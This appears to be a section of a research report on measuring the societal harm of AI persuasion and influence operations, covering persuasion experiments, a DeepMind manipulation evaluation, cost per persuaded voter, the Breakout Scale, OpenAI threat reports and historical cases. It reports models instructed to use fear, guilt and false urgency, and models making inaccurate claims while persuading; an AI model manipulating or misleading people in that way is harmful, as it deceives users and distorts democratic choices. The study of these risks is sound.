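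These results also make it risky to judge a model by how it behaves with a plain instruction. The researchers trained a second model to predict which of at least 12 possible replies would persuade best. Using these predictions to choose replies raised a small downloadable model's persuasive effect from about six points to nine, roughly the same as that of the less persuasive version of GPT-4o. Some later tests vary the instructions. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), which compares chatbots with videos of human advocates, uses both a plain instruction and one that calls for information.

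Researchers disagree about how much conversation adds to AI persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues found that conversation with a model was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model, but *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that interactive messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. The two studies covered different countries and issues, so it is hard to tell why their results differ. The size of the effect matters for influence operations because they can post messages far more easily than they can get people to talk.

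### Voters choosing between candidates

Lin, Czarnek and colleagues ran experiments to test whether models could change people's preferences between real candidates, and published the results in *Nature* in December 2025. They randomly assigned participants to talk with a model that argued for one of the two main candidates in a national election. They gave the model each person's initial preference and instructed it to be polite and stick to facts.

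*AI chatbots can sway voters more than traditional political ads*, from Science in Poland, describes an experiment with more than 2,300 Americans before the 2024 presidential election. The model supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point preference scale, while the model supporting Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 2.3 points towards him. These shifts are small, but the researchers put them at about four times the effect of traditional advertising in the 2016 and 2020 campaigns.

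The effects were about three times as large among more than 1,500 Canadians and 2,100 Poles before their 2025 elections. When the researchers stopped the model from citing facts, the effect fell by more than half in Canada and by 78% in Poland. Because the researchers changed only what the model could cite, this is better evidence than a correlation that information persuades people. Some of that information was wrong, and in all three countries the models supporting right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims.

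Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025). This could have made them more resistant than unsuspecting voters, or more willing to listen.

### AI against paid persuaders

A model could be persuasive without being more persuasive than the people campaigns already employ. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared leading models with several groups of people. In each case, the control group chatted with a model about a non-political topic. The models moved opinion by about 13 points.

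| Human persuaders | Number | Attitude shift (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the issues, were paid for about eight hours of research and could win £1,000. For the coaching, 43 of them practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place. No individual human persuader in the first two studies had a higher estimated effect than the AI's average. Among participants who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a person, depending on the group of human persuaders.

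The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. It averaged 294 words per reply and answered in under a second, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Participants were bad at spotting false claims, and whether they felt their partner had made things up had almost no relation to the share of claims that were inaccurate.

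If this explanation is right, the advantage could shrink in a phone call or on a doorstep, where nobody can deliver 300 words in a second. The experiment also disabled copying and pasting, so the human persuaders couldn't paste in prepared answers as a campaign worker might. It tested AI as a replacement for human persuaders and didn't measure the uplift a canvasser would get from using it.

### Manipulation

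The experiments above measure persuasion in general, but safety concerns are often about manipulation, which works by deception or by exploiting people's weaknesses. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind study, separately measures how often a model uses manipulative tactics and how often it changes people's minds.

The researchers gave Gemini 3 Pro a hidden goal, such as winning support for a policy. In one version they also told it to use manipulative techniques, and in the other they told it not to deceive anyone. The control group read one-sided information cards. This is a harder comparison than one with a control group that sees no argument, because it measures how much more the model persuades people than biased reading material does.

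An automated judge checked the conversations about public policy for eight manipulative techniques, such as appeals to fear or guilt and false urgency. It found at least one in 30.3% of replies when the model was instructed to manipulate and in 8.8% when it was not. Both versions changed opinions on policy more often than the cards did, and the difference between the two versions was not significant. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less opinion change. This is only a correlation, and a model may use guilt more often when someone is already resisting.

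The results also varied by subject and country. The model was most effective on finance and least effective on health. On health, the version without manipulative instructions was worse than the cards at strengthening views people already held. Participants in India differed significantly from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons. A developer that tested only British adults on public policy would therefore learn little about manipulation on financial topics in India.

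Ethics also limit what such a study can measure. The researchers couldn't deliberately cause serious harm, so they used fictional investment funds, food supplements and campaign groups, and told participants the truth afterwards.

### Opinions and actions

Researchers measure attitude shifts from what people say, which may differ from what they do. DeepMind therefore asked participants whether they would sign a petition, donate part of their bonus or take similar steps. On public policy, people who had talked to the model were more likely to agree to sign than those who had read the cards, but not significantly more likely to donate. On finance, they were more willing to stake their bonus on their chosen investment. On health, there was no significant difference in behaviour.

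Effects were larger in other experiments. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, a study of 14,779 people, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) found that AI raised the share who signed real petitions by up to 19.7 percentage points. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), between 22% and 61% of participants chose a sponsored book, depending on which of five conditions they were in. Random choice would have given 20%.

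The comparison with paid persuaders also included a test with real money. Participants talked to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years, then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give the charity. The AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence over the control group, and the canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence.

So AI can change behaviour, at least when the stakes are low, though none of these experiments observed how anyone voted. But in the petition study, Hackenburg and colleagues found no evidence of a correlation between effects on attitudes and effects on behaviour. This is a serious problem for using attitude shift to measure risk, because an evaluator who ranked models or instructions by how far they moved opinions could get the order wrong for actions, overrating or underrating the risk from any of them.

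### How long the effect lasts

Most persuasive effects shrink within weeks. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) followed up with its American participants after five weeks. The *Nature* experiments had a similar follow-up, according to a summary of *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*. The study of paid persuaders had the longest interval, with a follow-up in September 2026.

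| Study | Time since conversation | Share of AI's effect remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) | One month | 36% to 42% |
| Lin and colleagues | More than a month | About a third |
| Chen and colleagues | Five weeks | 57% on an index of three questions, about 38% on one of them |
| Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), paid persuaders | Five to ten months | 14% |

Chen and colleagues' two figures come from the same participants, so the choice of question alone can make an effect look much more or less durable.

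In the longest follow-up, AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% interval 0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect fell from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. As Hackenburg and colleagues argue, an effect that lasts for months is hard to explain as participants telling researchers what they wanted to hear. But the effect on donations had disappeared after about four and a half months.

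A campaign that reaches voters in the last week before an election would therefore keep most of its effect until they vote, while one that reaches them the previous winter would lose most of it. Repeated conversations might sustain or increase the effect, but these experiments did not test that.

### The cost of persuading a voter

Persuasion also requires reaching people, which costs money. Chen and colleagues included this cost by dividing the price of reaching one person by the chance that the person changes their mind.

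The researchers first ran two survey experiments with 10,417 people. Conversations with Anthropic's Claude were about as persuasive as a three-minute video in one experiment and as real campaign advertisements in the other. On whether illegal immigrants should qualify for lower college fees, both the chatbot and the three-minute video raised support by about 13 points at first and five points a month later. The researchers used the five-point figure for their cost estimates.

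The researchers then bought ads on Meta's platforms that invited people to talk to a chatbot, with and without a $1 reward. They also estimated the cost of recruiting people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take surveys.

| Method | Cost of reaching one person | Assumed chance of persuading them | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube advertisement | $0.05 | 1 in 2,000 | $100 |
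| Chatbot, through a Meta advertisement | $3.68 | 1 in 20 | $74 |
| Chatbot, through a Meta advertisement with a $1 reward | $2.64 | 1 in 20 | $53 |
| Chatbot, through Prolific | $2.39 | 1 in 20 | $48 |

The chatbot looks cheaper only because the researchers assumed that it would keep all of its survey effect in the real world, while a YouTube advertisement would keep just 1%. The 1% was the lowest estimate from the 12 experts they consulted. The median estimate was 14%, which would cut the cost of advertising to about $7 per persuaded voter, a small fraction of the chatbot's cost. If the chatbot also kept only 14% of its effect, it would cost about $340 to $530 per persuaded voter.

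The researchers' choice has some justification. Field experiments often find that campaigns have almost no effect, and experts tend to be overconfident about persuasion. Someone who replies to a chatbot is also paying more attention than someone waiting for an advertisement to end. But the researchers noticed that people recruited through Meta engaged less than those recruited through Prolific, so the chatbot's effect probably needs some discount too. Until someone measures that discount, the estimates can't show which method is cheaper.

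The term "persuaded voter" is also too strong, because the participants changed their views on a policy, and some of them would have voted the same way regardless.

Reaching enough people was another obstacle for chatbots. Prolific had only about 110,000 active users in the United States, enough to yield about 5,500 persuaded voters. Of the 8,253 people who saw the Meta advertisement with a reward, 73 wrote at least two messages to the chatbot. At that response rate, showing the advertisement to 130 million American adults would persuade about 57,000 of them.

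This estimate measures what an attacker would spend, whereas the dollar figures in SB 53 and OpenAI's policies measure what victims would lose. At $53 each, persuading 57,000 voters would cost about $3 million, but that figure doesn't show whether the harm would exceed $1 billion. A falling cost per persuaded voter is a bad sign because more groups can afford to try. The estimate would therefore help predict the number of attempts in the formula for expected harm.

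Running the model cost only about five cents per conversation, so cheaper computing would hardly change the total. Most of the money was spent on getting people to talk to it. A more persuasive model would lower the total more, because doubling the effect would halve the cost per voter persuaded.

### Real campaigns and opposing messages

Participants in most of these experiments were people who take online surveys for money, and many spent ten minutes or more discussing politics because a researcher asked them to. The response to the Meta advertisements suggests that few people would spend that long discussing politics with a stranger's chatbot.

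However, people increasingly start the conversation themselves. About half of American adults reported using chatbots, and 42% of users said they used them to search for information (McQue, 2026, *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*). Before the 2026 midterm elections, some chatbots recommended candidates or gave wrong facts about voting. Whoever controls a popular chatbot can reach voters without paying for advertisements, so the main cost in Chen and colleagues' study would largely disappear.

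CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* reported in October that campaigns were also experimenting with AI text messages in the midterms, sometimes to persuade voters. To find out whether the messages worked, a campaign would have to withhold them from a random group of voters and later compare that group with the voters who received them. None of the experiments described here did this with a campaign's own voters, so the evidence on real elections is much weaker than the evidence on survey participants.

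Voters in a real election also hear from both sides. In the experiments on candidates and in those with paid persuaders, participants heard only one side in each conversation. The American results give a rough idea of how much the opposing effects could cancel out. If Trump and Harris supporters each talked to the model arguing for the other candidate, the average preference would move by only 0.8 points, towards Harris. This assumes that the two models reach equal numbers of people and that nobody talks to both.

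The effects would cancel less if one side had a much better model or far more conversations. Hackenburg and colleagues also point out that equal access wouldn't guarantee a fair contest, because the companies that build models could decide which positions the models will argue for.

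## Measuring the effect of influence operations on a society

An influence operation is a coordinated and usually concealed effort to change what a population believes or does. Unlike a persuasion experiment, whose participants have agreed to read or talk, it has to find an audience first. Its effect on a society then depends on several further steps, and different people hold the data on each.

| Step | What can be counted | Who usually has the data |
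|---|---|---|
| Content produced | Posts, articles, videos, fake accounts | The operators, AI companies that see the prompts, platforms |
| People reached | Views and followers | Platforms and news sites |
| People engaged | Likes, shares, comments | Platforms, and outsiders where the counts are public |
| Beliefs changed | Answers to repeated surveys | Academics and pollsters |
| Behaviour changed | Votes, donations, attendance at protests | Survey researchers, mostly from what people report |
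| Institution damaged | Annulled elections, official responses, trust in elections | Courts, governments, pollsters |

OpenAI can see that someone used ChatGPT to write a comment, but it has to search the internet to find out where the comment appeared, and it can't tell whether anyone believed it. Wanless (2020) noted in *On Disinformation* that most of what is known about influence operations comes from social media companies' data, which is much better for the early steps of an operation than for the later ones.

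Success at one step also doesn't reliably predict success at the next. OpenAI's threat report *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes a user linked to the Russian network Rybar who generated seven tweets with a single prompt. Six appeared on X, each from a different account. One got more than 150,000 views from an account with over 600,000 followers, while another got 57 views from an account with 827 followers, so the size of the existing audience probably mattered far more than the text. The same report covers a Chinese unit that recorded more than 50,000 posts on over 200 Western platforms. By the unit's own count, fewer than 150 posts, or 0.3%, got more than 300 shares or comments.

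### From reach to votes

Suppose a covert campaign targets an election with 10 million voters. It reaches 5% of them, and 20% of those people engage with what they see. Among those who engage, support for the campaign's candidate rises by three percentage points, and half of that shift lasts until election day. These numbers are invented.

10,000,000 × 5% × 20% × 3% × 50% = 1,500 votes

So the campaign reaches 500,000 people, engages 100,000 and persuades 3,000, of whom 1,500 stay persuaded. This calculation holds only if "three points" means that 3% of the people engaged change sides, rather than that their attitudes move three points on the 100-point scale many persuasion experiments use.

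| Change to the example | Votes gained |
|---|---|
| None | 1,500 |
| The campaign reaches 20% of voters instead of 5% | 6,000 |
| 2% of those reached engage, instead of 20% | 150 |
| The shift is ten points instead of three | 5,000 |
| 14% of the shift lasts, as in the longest follow-up of AI persuasion | 420 |
| Nine in ten of those who engage already support the candidate | 150 |
| All four percentages are half as large | About 94 |
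| All four percentages are twice as large | 24,000 |

The last two rows matter most for estimating a real campaign's effect. An analyst who knew each input to within a factor of two, which would be unusually precise, could say only that the campaign gained between 94 and 24,000 votes.

Whether 1,500 votes change an election's result depends on the margin. If 1,500 people switch from one leading candidate to the other, the gap between the two changes by 3,000, because one side loses each vote that the other gains. If the campaign only persuades 1,500 opponents to stay at home, the gap changes by 1,500. George W. Bush won Florida in 2000, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes, so either shift could have reversed that result. A candidate who wins the invented election by five points is 500,000 votes ahead, and the campaign wouldn't change the result. The model, the messages and the number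 of people persuaded could be the same in both cases, so testing the model before release can't show whether a campaign will change the result.

### The Breakout Scale

Investigators rarely have the data to fill in the formula, so they usually rate an operation by how far its material spreads. *The Breakout Scale* (Nimmo, 2020) proposed the most common way of doing this. Nimmo, then director of investigations at the research company Graphika, wanted researchers to be able to compare operations as soon as they found them, using evidence that others could check. The think tank Brookings, which published the scale, describes it as a way to measure impact without measuring changes in the targets' behaviour.

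OpenAI uses the scale in its threat reports. The right-hand column shows some of its ratings from 2026.

| Category | How far the operation has spread | OpenAI's ratings in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| One | One community on one platform | Chinese accounts criticising US tariffs and technology policy |
| Two | One community on several platforms, or several communities on one | Iranian batches of social media comments |
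| Three | Several communities on several platforms | Posts promoting a supposed think tank, the International Burke Institute (low end); Rybar content (top end) |
| Four | Mainstream media | Articles planted in African and Argentine news sites (both low end); Iranian articles under false names |
| Five | Politicians, celebrities or other prominent people | Russian operation in Latin America |
| Six | A policy response or other concrete action, or a call for violence | None |

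Most operations rank near the bottom of the scale. OpenAI reported on five in May 2024 and rated none above Two, according to Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops* (2024). The Chinese accounts in the first row, described in OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), got little or no engagement. A related campaign blamed data centres for rising electricity bills, and OpenAI found no sign that it had shifted public opinion. CyberScoop pointed out that OpenAI isn't a neutral party, since it has sought money to build data centres. Nimmo, who invented the scale, is now OpenAI's principal investigator and wrote that report, so he is also one of the people applying the scale.

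OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* gave the highest rating so far in October 2026. Russian operators appear to have controlled a research centre in Latin America through an invented director called Mia Clark, and its local staff apparently didn't know who they worked for. The operators said they had posed as an education authority in Lima and told schools to hold events about Ukraine featuring Stepan Bandera, a nationalist leader whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. A Peruvian outlet reported that one school had held such an event. After a Polish news report on it, a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested banning people who professed support for Bandera from entering the country, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026).

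OpenAI rated the operation Category Five, the first it had disrupted at that level. It was arguably a Six, since a school holding an event looks like concrete action. The operation also released a fake recording in which a water company employee said that the Bolivian government was about to cut off water to La Paz. *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the government issued a denial. Either rating depends on how a few officials and politicians reacted. Nobody measured whether Peruvians, Poles or Bolivians thought differently about Ukraine or their own governments afterwards.

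The Iranian operation in the same report used seven invented journalists to place almost 100 articles in about a dozen small and medium outlets. OpenAI rated the articles Category Four, although many attracted few comments or reactions. It rated the operation's social media comments Category Two.

A higher category doesn't necessarily mean a larger audience. In February, OpenAI put a likely Russian operation at the low end of Category Four because African news sites had published articles by a "Dr Manuel Godsin", who doesn't seem to exist. The operation's largest known Facebook page had about 3,000 followers. Rybar's main Telegram channel has about 1.4 million subscribers, but OpenAI put the Rybar content in Category Three because no mainstream outlet had picked it up.

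According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), OpenAI finds that, of the 30 operations it has exposed, those that place material in real media tend to reach further than those that rely on fake accounts. That is plausible, since a newspaper already has readers. But if OpenAI judges reach by the scale, part of the pattern is true by definition, because an operation qualifies for Category Four by getting coverage in a mainstream outlet.

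### What the ratings miss

Operators' internal reports can't reliably fill the gaps, because operators may exaggerate their influence. The Russian operators in Latin America, for example, took credit for events they had nothing to do with, presumably to impress their superiors. OpenAI often sees such reports because operators ask ChatGPT to write or polish them, and it treats their claims as leads to check against public evidence.

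The ratings also leave out activity that the public can't see. OpenAI gave a low Two to the public side of an operation that ran an X account called Focus Lens News, but said it had too little evidence to assess the operation's social engineering, meaning attempts to trick particular people into giving up information or access.

Some influence operations don't need a large audience. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* argues that the Breakout Scale works for operations that try to go viral but fails for those that try to build relationships. Its main example is a service that Anthropic exposed in April 2025, which ran fake social media personas for paying clients. Anthropic said that assessing such operations required measuring how well the personas had become part of a community. The paper proposes a framework that covers this, one-to-one conversations between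 people and AI, and the information contained in AI models.

Chatbots also complicate the use of a scale that dates from 2020. On October 20, 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, a video that was probably AI-generated falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate, of misconduct. Google's and Microsoft's AI tools then repeated falsehoods from the video, which researchers have linked to Russia, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. It isn't obvious whether a chatbot's answer should count as another platform, mainstream media or neither. Shares and newspaper articles are public, but usually only the user and the company have a record of an answer in a private chat.

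Foreign governments may start deliberately trying to influence what chatbots tell people who use them to search. *Russia, China and Iran Harness AI for US Midterm Disinformation* (Drozdiak, 2026) reported concern about this before the midterm elections.

### Russian accounts in the 2016 US election

To find out whether an operation changed beliefs or votes, researchers need to know what particular people saw and what those people thought before and after. *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues, 2023) matched survey answers from 1,496 American Twitter users to the posts that had appeared in each person's feed. The users answered questions in April 2016 and again just before the November election, and the polling company YouGov asked them afterwards how they had voted.

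One study estimated that posts from the Internet Research Agency, a company closely linked to the Russian government, could have reached 32 million Americans on Twitter in eight months. But 1% of the users in the study accounted for 70% of the exposure, and 10% accounted for 98%. In the last month of the campaign, the median user's feed contained no Russian posts. The average was about four a day, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians.

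The people who received the posts were also unlikely to be converted. Strong Republicans had about nine times as many in their feeds as Democrats or independents. This resembles the row in the invented example where nine in ten of the people who engage already support the candidate, which cuts the gain from 1,500 votes to 150.

Eady and colleagues found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in people's views on eight policy issues, their ideology, how polarised they thought the candidates were, or how they voted. A study that is too small can miss a real relationship, so the researchers calculated how large a relationship they could rule out. For 17 of the 18 measures of opinion and polarisation, they ruled out anything above a fifth of a standard deviation. This limit is fairly loose. If answers on a 100-point scale had a standard deviation of 30 points, it would allow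 a difference of up to six points, about what a human persuader achieved in the conversation experiments. The actual estimates were only around a twentieth of a standard deviation.

The central estimate for votes was that exposure had lowered support for Donald Trump by 0.18 percentage points, with a 90% interval from a fall of 1.15 points to a rise of 0.78. The researchers compared this with Trump's margin of 0.77 points in Wisconsin, one of several states that Hillary Clinton would have needed to win. But a voter who switches between the two candidates changes the margin by two votes, so a rise of 0.78 points in Trump's support could change the margin by 1.56 points. The estimate also applies only to Twitter users, who were about a fifth of American adults. If they were also a fifth of voters, the top of the interval would change the overall margin by about 0.3 points, less than half of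 Trump's margin in Wisconsin.

So the Russian posts on Twitter very probably didn't decide the election. The study can't show much about the rest of the Russian effort, because it didn't cover Facebook, images and videos, or the hacking allegedly meant to expose damaging information about candidates. It also didn't randomly assign people to see Russian posts, so some other difference between users could have hidden an effect or created the appearance of one.

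### Harm without a count of votes

Eady and colleagues also warn that an operation can do damage through the reaction it provokes, even if it persuades nobody. Romania's 2024 presidential election is a clear case. Călin Georgescu, a far-right outsider, unexpectedly won the first round in November with about 23% of the vote. Romanian intelligence documents then described a coordinated campaign for him on TikTok, and in December the Constitutional Court annulled the election shortly before the run-off. Romania reran the whole election in May 2025.

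Nobody has established how many votes the campaign moved. Georgescu finished about 350,000 votes ahead of the candidate in third place, so the campaign could have decided his place in the run-off only if its effect was very large. The candidates in second and third place were fewer than 3,000 votes apart, a gap that even the small campaign in the invented example could have closed.

The campaign did institutional harm whether or not it put Georgescu in the run-off. Either covert manipulation corrupted a national election, or a court threw out more than nine million votes because of a campaign that hadn't changed the outcome, and both would give many Romanians reason to trust the next election less. The annulment would presumably put the operation in Category Six on the Breakout Scale, but the operation wouldn't register under a cutoff in deaths or property damage. The case is weak evidence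 about AI, though, because the allegations centred on coordinated accounts and paid influencers.

Pollsters can ask people every year whether they trust elections, but a fall in trust is hard to attribute to one operation. Trust also changes when people's preferred party loses, when officials make mistakes and when politicians claim fraud. Publicity about foreign interference could lower it too, so investigators who exaggerate an operation's success may help it succeed.

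Convincing fakes also make it easier to deny real evidence. A politician caught on a genuine recording can say AI produced it, and voters who have heard about cases like the Bolivian water recording have some reason to believe the denial. This harms people who were never deceived by a fake. Researchers could measure part of this harm by playing the same genuine recording to two randomly assigned groups, telling one group that the speaker calls it a fake, and comparing how many people in each group believe the recording is real. They would still have to estimate how often such denials succeed in real scandals.

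**Imitating public opinion.** Fake personas can influence a decision without changing what any member of the public believes. In 2025, a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked for a plan to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who is now Japan's prime minister. The plan included sending Japanese politicians complaints from email accounts posing as foreign residents. ChatGPT refused to help. A legislator who received 500 such emails might change position on immigration, but a survey of residents would show no effect.

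AI makes influence operations easier because one operator can run many personas that write differently, remember earlier conversations and answer each other. Researchers sometimes call such a group a swarm. The main danger is that people will misjudge what others think, and then keep quiet or go along with a majority that doesn't exist. To measure this, researchers would need to ask people both what they think and what they believe others think, then compare those guesses with a representative poll.

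**Silencing critics.** The Takaichi operation seems to have gone ahead without ChatGPT and had almost no visible audience. Of its memes that OpenAI found on the art site Pixiv, the most viewed had 108 views. But the same user's reports described harassment of Chinese dissidents, including a fake obituary for one of them and operators who posed as US immigration officials to warn another about public statements. According to the reports, some targets posted less or gave up entirely. OpenAI couldn't confirm most of this, and some of the named targets were still active in November 2025. When such a campaign works, its targets post less, so a scale based on how far content spreads would tend to miss it.

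### Are the effects small?

Sceptics have good reasons to expect influence operations to have little effect. Most research on ordinary election campaigns, which have more money and can operate openly, finds very small effects on how people vote. Foreign posts compete with a much larger volume of domestic political posts, and the people who see the most foreign posts often already agree with them. By OpenAI's ratings, most influence operations that use AI don't get past the early steps.

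The usual reply is that the 2016 results concern weaker tools. People mostly saw the Internet Research Agency's posts because someone they followed had retweeted them. The agency couldn't hold a separate conversation with each reader, whereas AI can, and conversations with AI have moved opinions by around ten points in experiments. AI also helps foreign operators write like native speakers. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that AI had helped the Iranian operation write articles that legitimate outlets would publish, which the operation would have struggled to do a few years ago.

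This reply is only partly convincing. Cheaper and better text mainly helps operations produce content, which was seldom what limited them. The Internet Research Agency had no trouble producing enough posts, and the Rybar tweets show that text achieves little when the account posting it has few followers. OpenAI judged that its two October cases closely resembled complex operations from before AI, except that AI made some of the work easier. In the Russian case, the operators mostly used ChatGPT to write reports to their superiors.

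The reply is stronger where AI changes how people are reached. An article in a real newspaper already has readers, and a popular chatbot that repeats a falsehood reaches people who asked a question and may trust the answer. The experiments suggest that conversation can persuade, while the 2016 study suggests that scattered posts mostly don't. So an operation that drew many people into conversation could have effects that we wouldn't expect from the older null results. It would still have to get people to talk, which Chen and colleagues' advertisements mostly failed to do.

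Better evidence would require a study like Eady and colleagues', but of an operation that used current AI. It would need surveys before and after, and a record of what each person saw. For private conversations with chatbots, only the companies that run them could supply that record, and they would need their users' consent to share it.

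## Converting persuasion harm into deaths and dollars

Persuasion can kill people and cost them money, so the claim that its harm can't be measured in deaths or dollars needs testing. Researchers have estimated deaths caused by a radio station's calls for genocide and by false beliefs about COVID-19. Others have measured the fall in share prices after a false report and economic losses in countries whose governments weakened democracy. Hardly any of this evidence involves AI, but an estimate for AI persuasion would have to use the same methods.

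### Hate radio in Rwanda

In 1994, Hutu extremists who had taken over Rwanda's government led a genocide that killed at least 500,000 members of the Tutsi minority. The radio station RTLM called for the extermination of the Tutsi and made clear that the government would not punish people who took part. *Propaganda and Conflict* (Yanagizawa-Drott, 2014) used the country's hills to estimate how much of the violence the station caused.

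A hill can block a transmitter's signal from reaching one village while a similar village nearby receives it. Yanagizawa-Drott predicted reception in 1,065 villages and compared villages within the same local district, adjusting for altitude and distance from the transmitter. Whether a hill stands in the way is close to random, so the villages should otherwise be alike. He measured violence by the number of people whom local courts later prosecuted.

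Prosecutions were 62% to 69% higher in villages with full RTLM coverage than in villages with none. Reception of Radio Rwanda, a much less extreme station, made no significant difference, which suggests that the content of the broadcasts mattered. Militia violence also rose in villages within ten kilometres of villages that could hear RTLM, perhaps because listeners recruited their neighbours. Overall, Yanagizawa-Drott attributed 9.9% of participants, about 51,000 people, to RTLM. The share was 29% for militia violence and 6.5% for violence by people outside organised groups.

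He had no village records of deaths. If deaths were proportional to prosecutions, RTLM caused about 50,000 deaths, but he calls this assumption speculative. It greatly affects the estimate, because militias were a small minority of the perpetrators and probably did most of the killing. If they had done all of it, the same estimates would imply 29% of 500,000 deaths, or 145,000.

Later research disputes Yanagizawa-Drott's finding. *Research casts more doubt on the assumption that ‘hate speech’ causes violence*, written for the free-speech group FIRE and whose author also published a critique in the journal *Civil Wars*, argues that radio reception is a poor measure of who listened. Rwandans often listened in groups where the signal was good, and one militia member listened on the roof of his shop, then climbed down to tell people what he had heard. Random errors of this kind would normally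 make a real effect look smaller, so they don't explain why Yanagizawa-Drott found one. The critic also found that a statistical model predicted violence almost equally well without the radio data. But a cause of a tenth of the violence could add very little to a prediction when villages differ in so many other ways, so this isn't strong evidence against an effect either.

A more serious challenge comes from *How Radio Affects Violent Conflict* (2024), a re-analysis in which Nyseth Nzitatira, Billing and Edgerton used what they describe as more accurate measures of coverage and participation. They found that violence was more likely to start immediately in areas with coverage, but found no significant link between coverage and how many people took part. If they are right, the figure of 50,000 deaths loses its basis. The station could still have caused deaths, since an earlier start may have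 left victims less time to escape.

Straus, who interviewed more than 200 perpetrators, concluded that the radio had a "marginal but real impact". He argued that the broadcasts mattered only in combination with the wider violence. Good Authority's *Rhetoric and Violence in the Rwandan Genocide II*, commenting on an early version of Yanagizawa-Drott's study, pointed out that an estimate of the average effect can't disprove his argument. Such a combination also makes it harder to divide the death toll among causes. If a massacre needed both a militia and a broadcast, removing either would have prevented it, so an analyst could attribute all of its deaths to each.

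The estimates therefore range from very few deaths to 145,000. Even 1% of the death toll would be 5,000 people, a hundred times California's cutoff of 50, so deaths are a workable unit for measuring the harm of propaganda that leads to mass killing. But RTLM was in effect broadcasting for a government that was organising a genocide during a civil war, so its effect is weak evidence of what the same messages would do elsewhere.

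### Vaccine refusal in Canada

The Council of Canadian Academies' *Fault Lines* (2023) estimates how many Canadians died because they believed misinformation about COVID-19. An expert panel commissioned a simulation of the population aged 12 and over from March to November 2021. The panel first matched the simulation to the real course of the pandemic, with about 7,900 deaths, then reran it with more people willing to be vaccinated.

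To decide how many more, the panel used a survey in which 7% of adults were reluctant to be vaccinated and another 7% refused. Among the reluctant, 34% believed that COVID-19 was a hoax or exaggerated, as did 73% of those who refused. The first scenario assumes that everyone who held this belief would have accepted vaccination without it.

| Change in the simulation | Extra people vaccinated | Deaths avoided | Hospital costs avoided |
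|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody believes COVID-19 is a hoax or exaggerated | 2.35 million | 2,800 | C$299 million |
| Nobody believes vaccines cause many problems that are covered up | 3.23 million | 2,900 | C$372 million |
| Everyone accepts vaccination | 4.33 million | 3,000 | C$387 million |

The first scenario avoids almost as many deaths as the third with about half as many extra vaccinations. The panel explains that much of the benefit came from vaccinating people earlier, especially older people before the autumn wave.

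The estimate is cautious in one respect, because the simulation doesn't let infection rates fall as more people get vaccinated. But it probably exaggerates the effect of the belief. Some people who already distrusted doctors or the government may have decided against the vaccine first and called the pandemic a hoax afterwards. The panel cites an experiment in Britain and the United States in which seeing five misleading images reduced people's intention to get vaccinated by about 6%. This shows that misinformation can put people off vaccines, but not that every believer would otherwise have agreed to one.

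If only one in ten would have, and deaths fell in proportion, the toll would be 280, which is still more than 50. However, the panel measured what people believed but not where they had learned it, so nobody can say how many deaths came from a particular campaign, platform or politician. A developer trying to estimate how many deaths its model might add would have the same problem.

The same harm looks much smaller in dollars. The C$299 million covers only hospital care and is below California's $1 billion limit, even though the deaths are 56 times the limit for people. At the roughly $8 million per death that Righetti used for an engineered epidemic, the 2,800 deaths would come to about $23 billion. Including the value of lives can therefore raise a dollar figure for persuasion almost a hundredfold.

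### False reports and share prices

In April 2013, hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and posted a false report that explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. US markets plunged within three minutes. Daily Maverick (2013) cited Reuters data showing that the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, briefly lost $136.5 billion. All the major indexes closed higher that day, according to Newsday.

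In May 2023, a fake image of an explosion at the Pentagon spread on social media. The Star's *Fake image of a Pentagon explosion briefly goes viral* (2023) reported that many observers suspected AI had made it. The S&P 500 fell to 0.29% below its previous close and recovered after about ten minutes. An analyst quoted by the Deccan Herald thought the fall was small for such alarming news.

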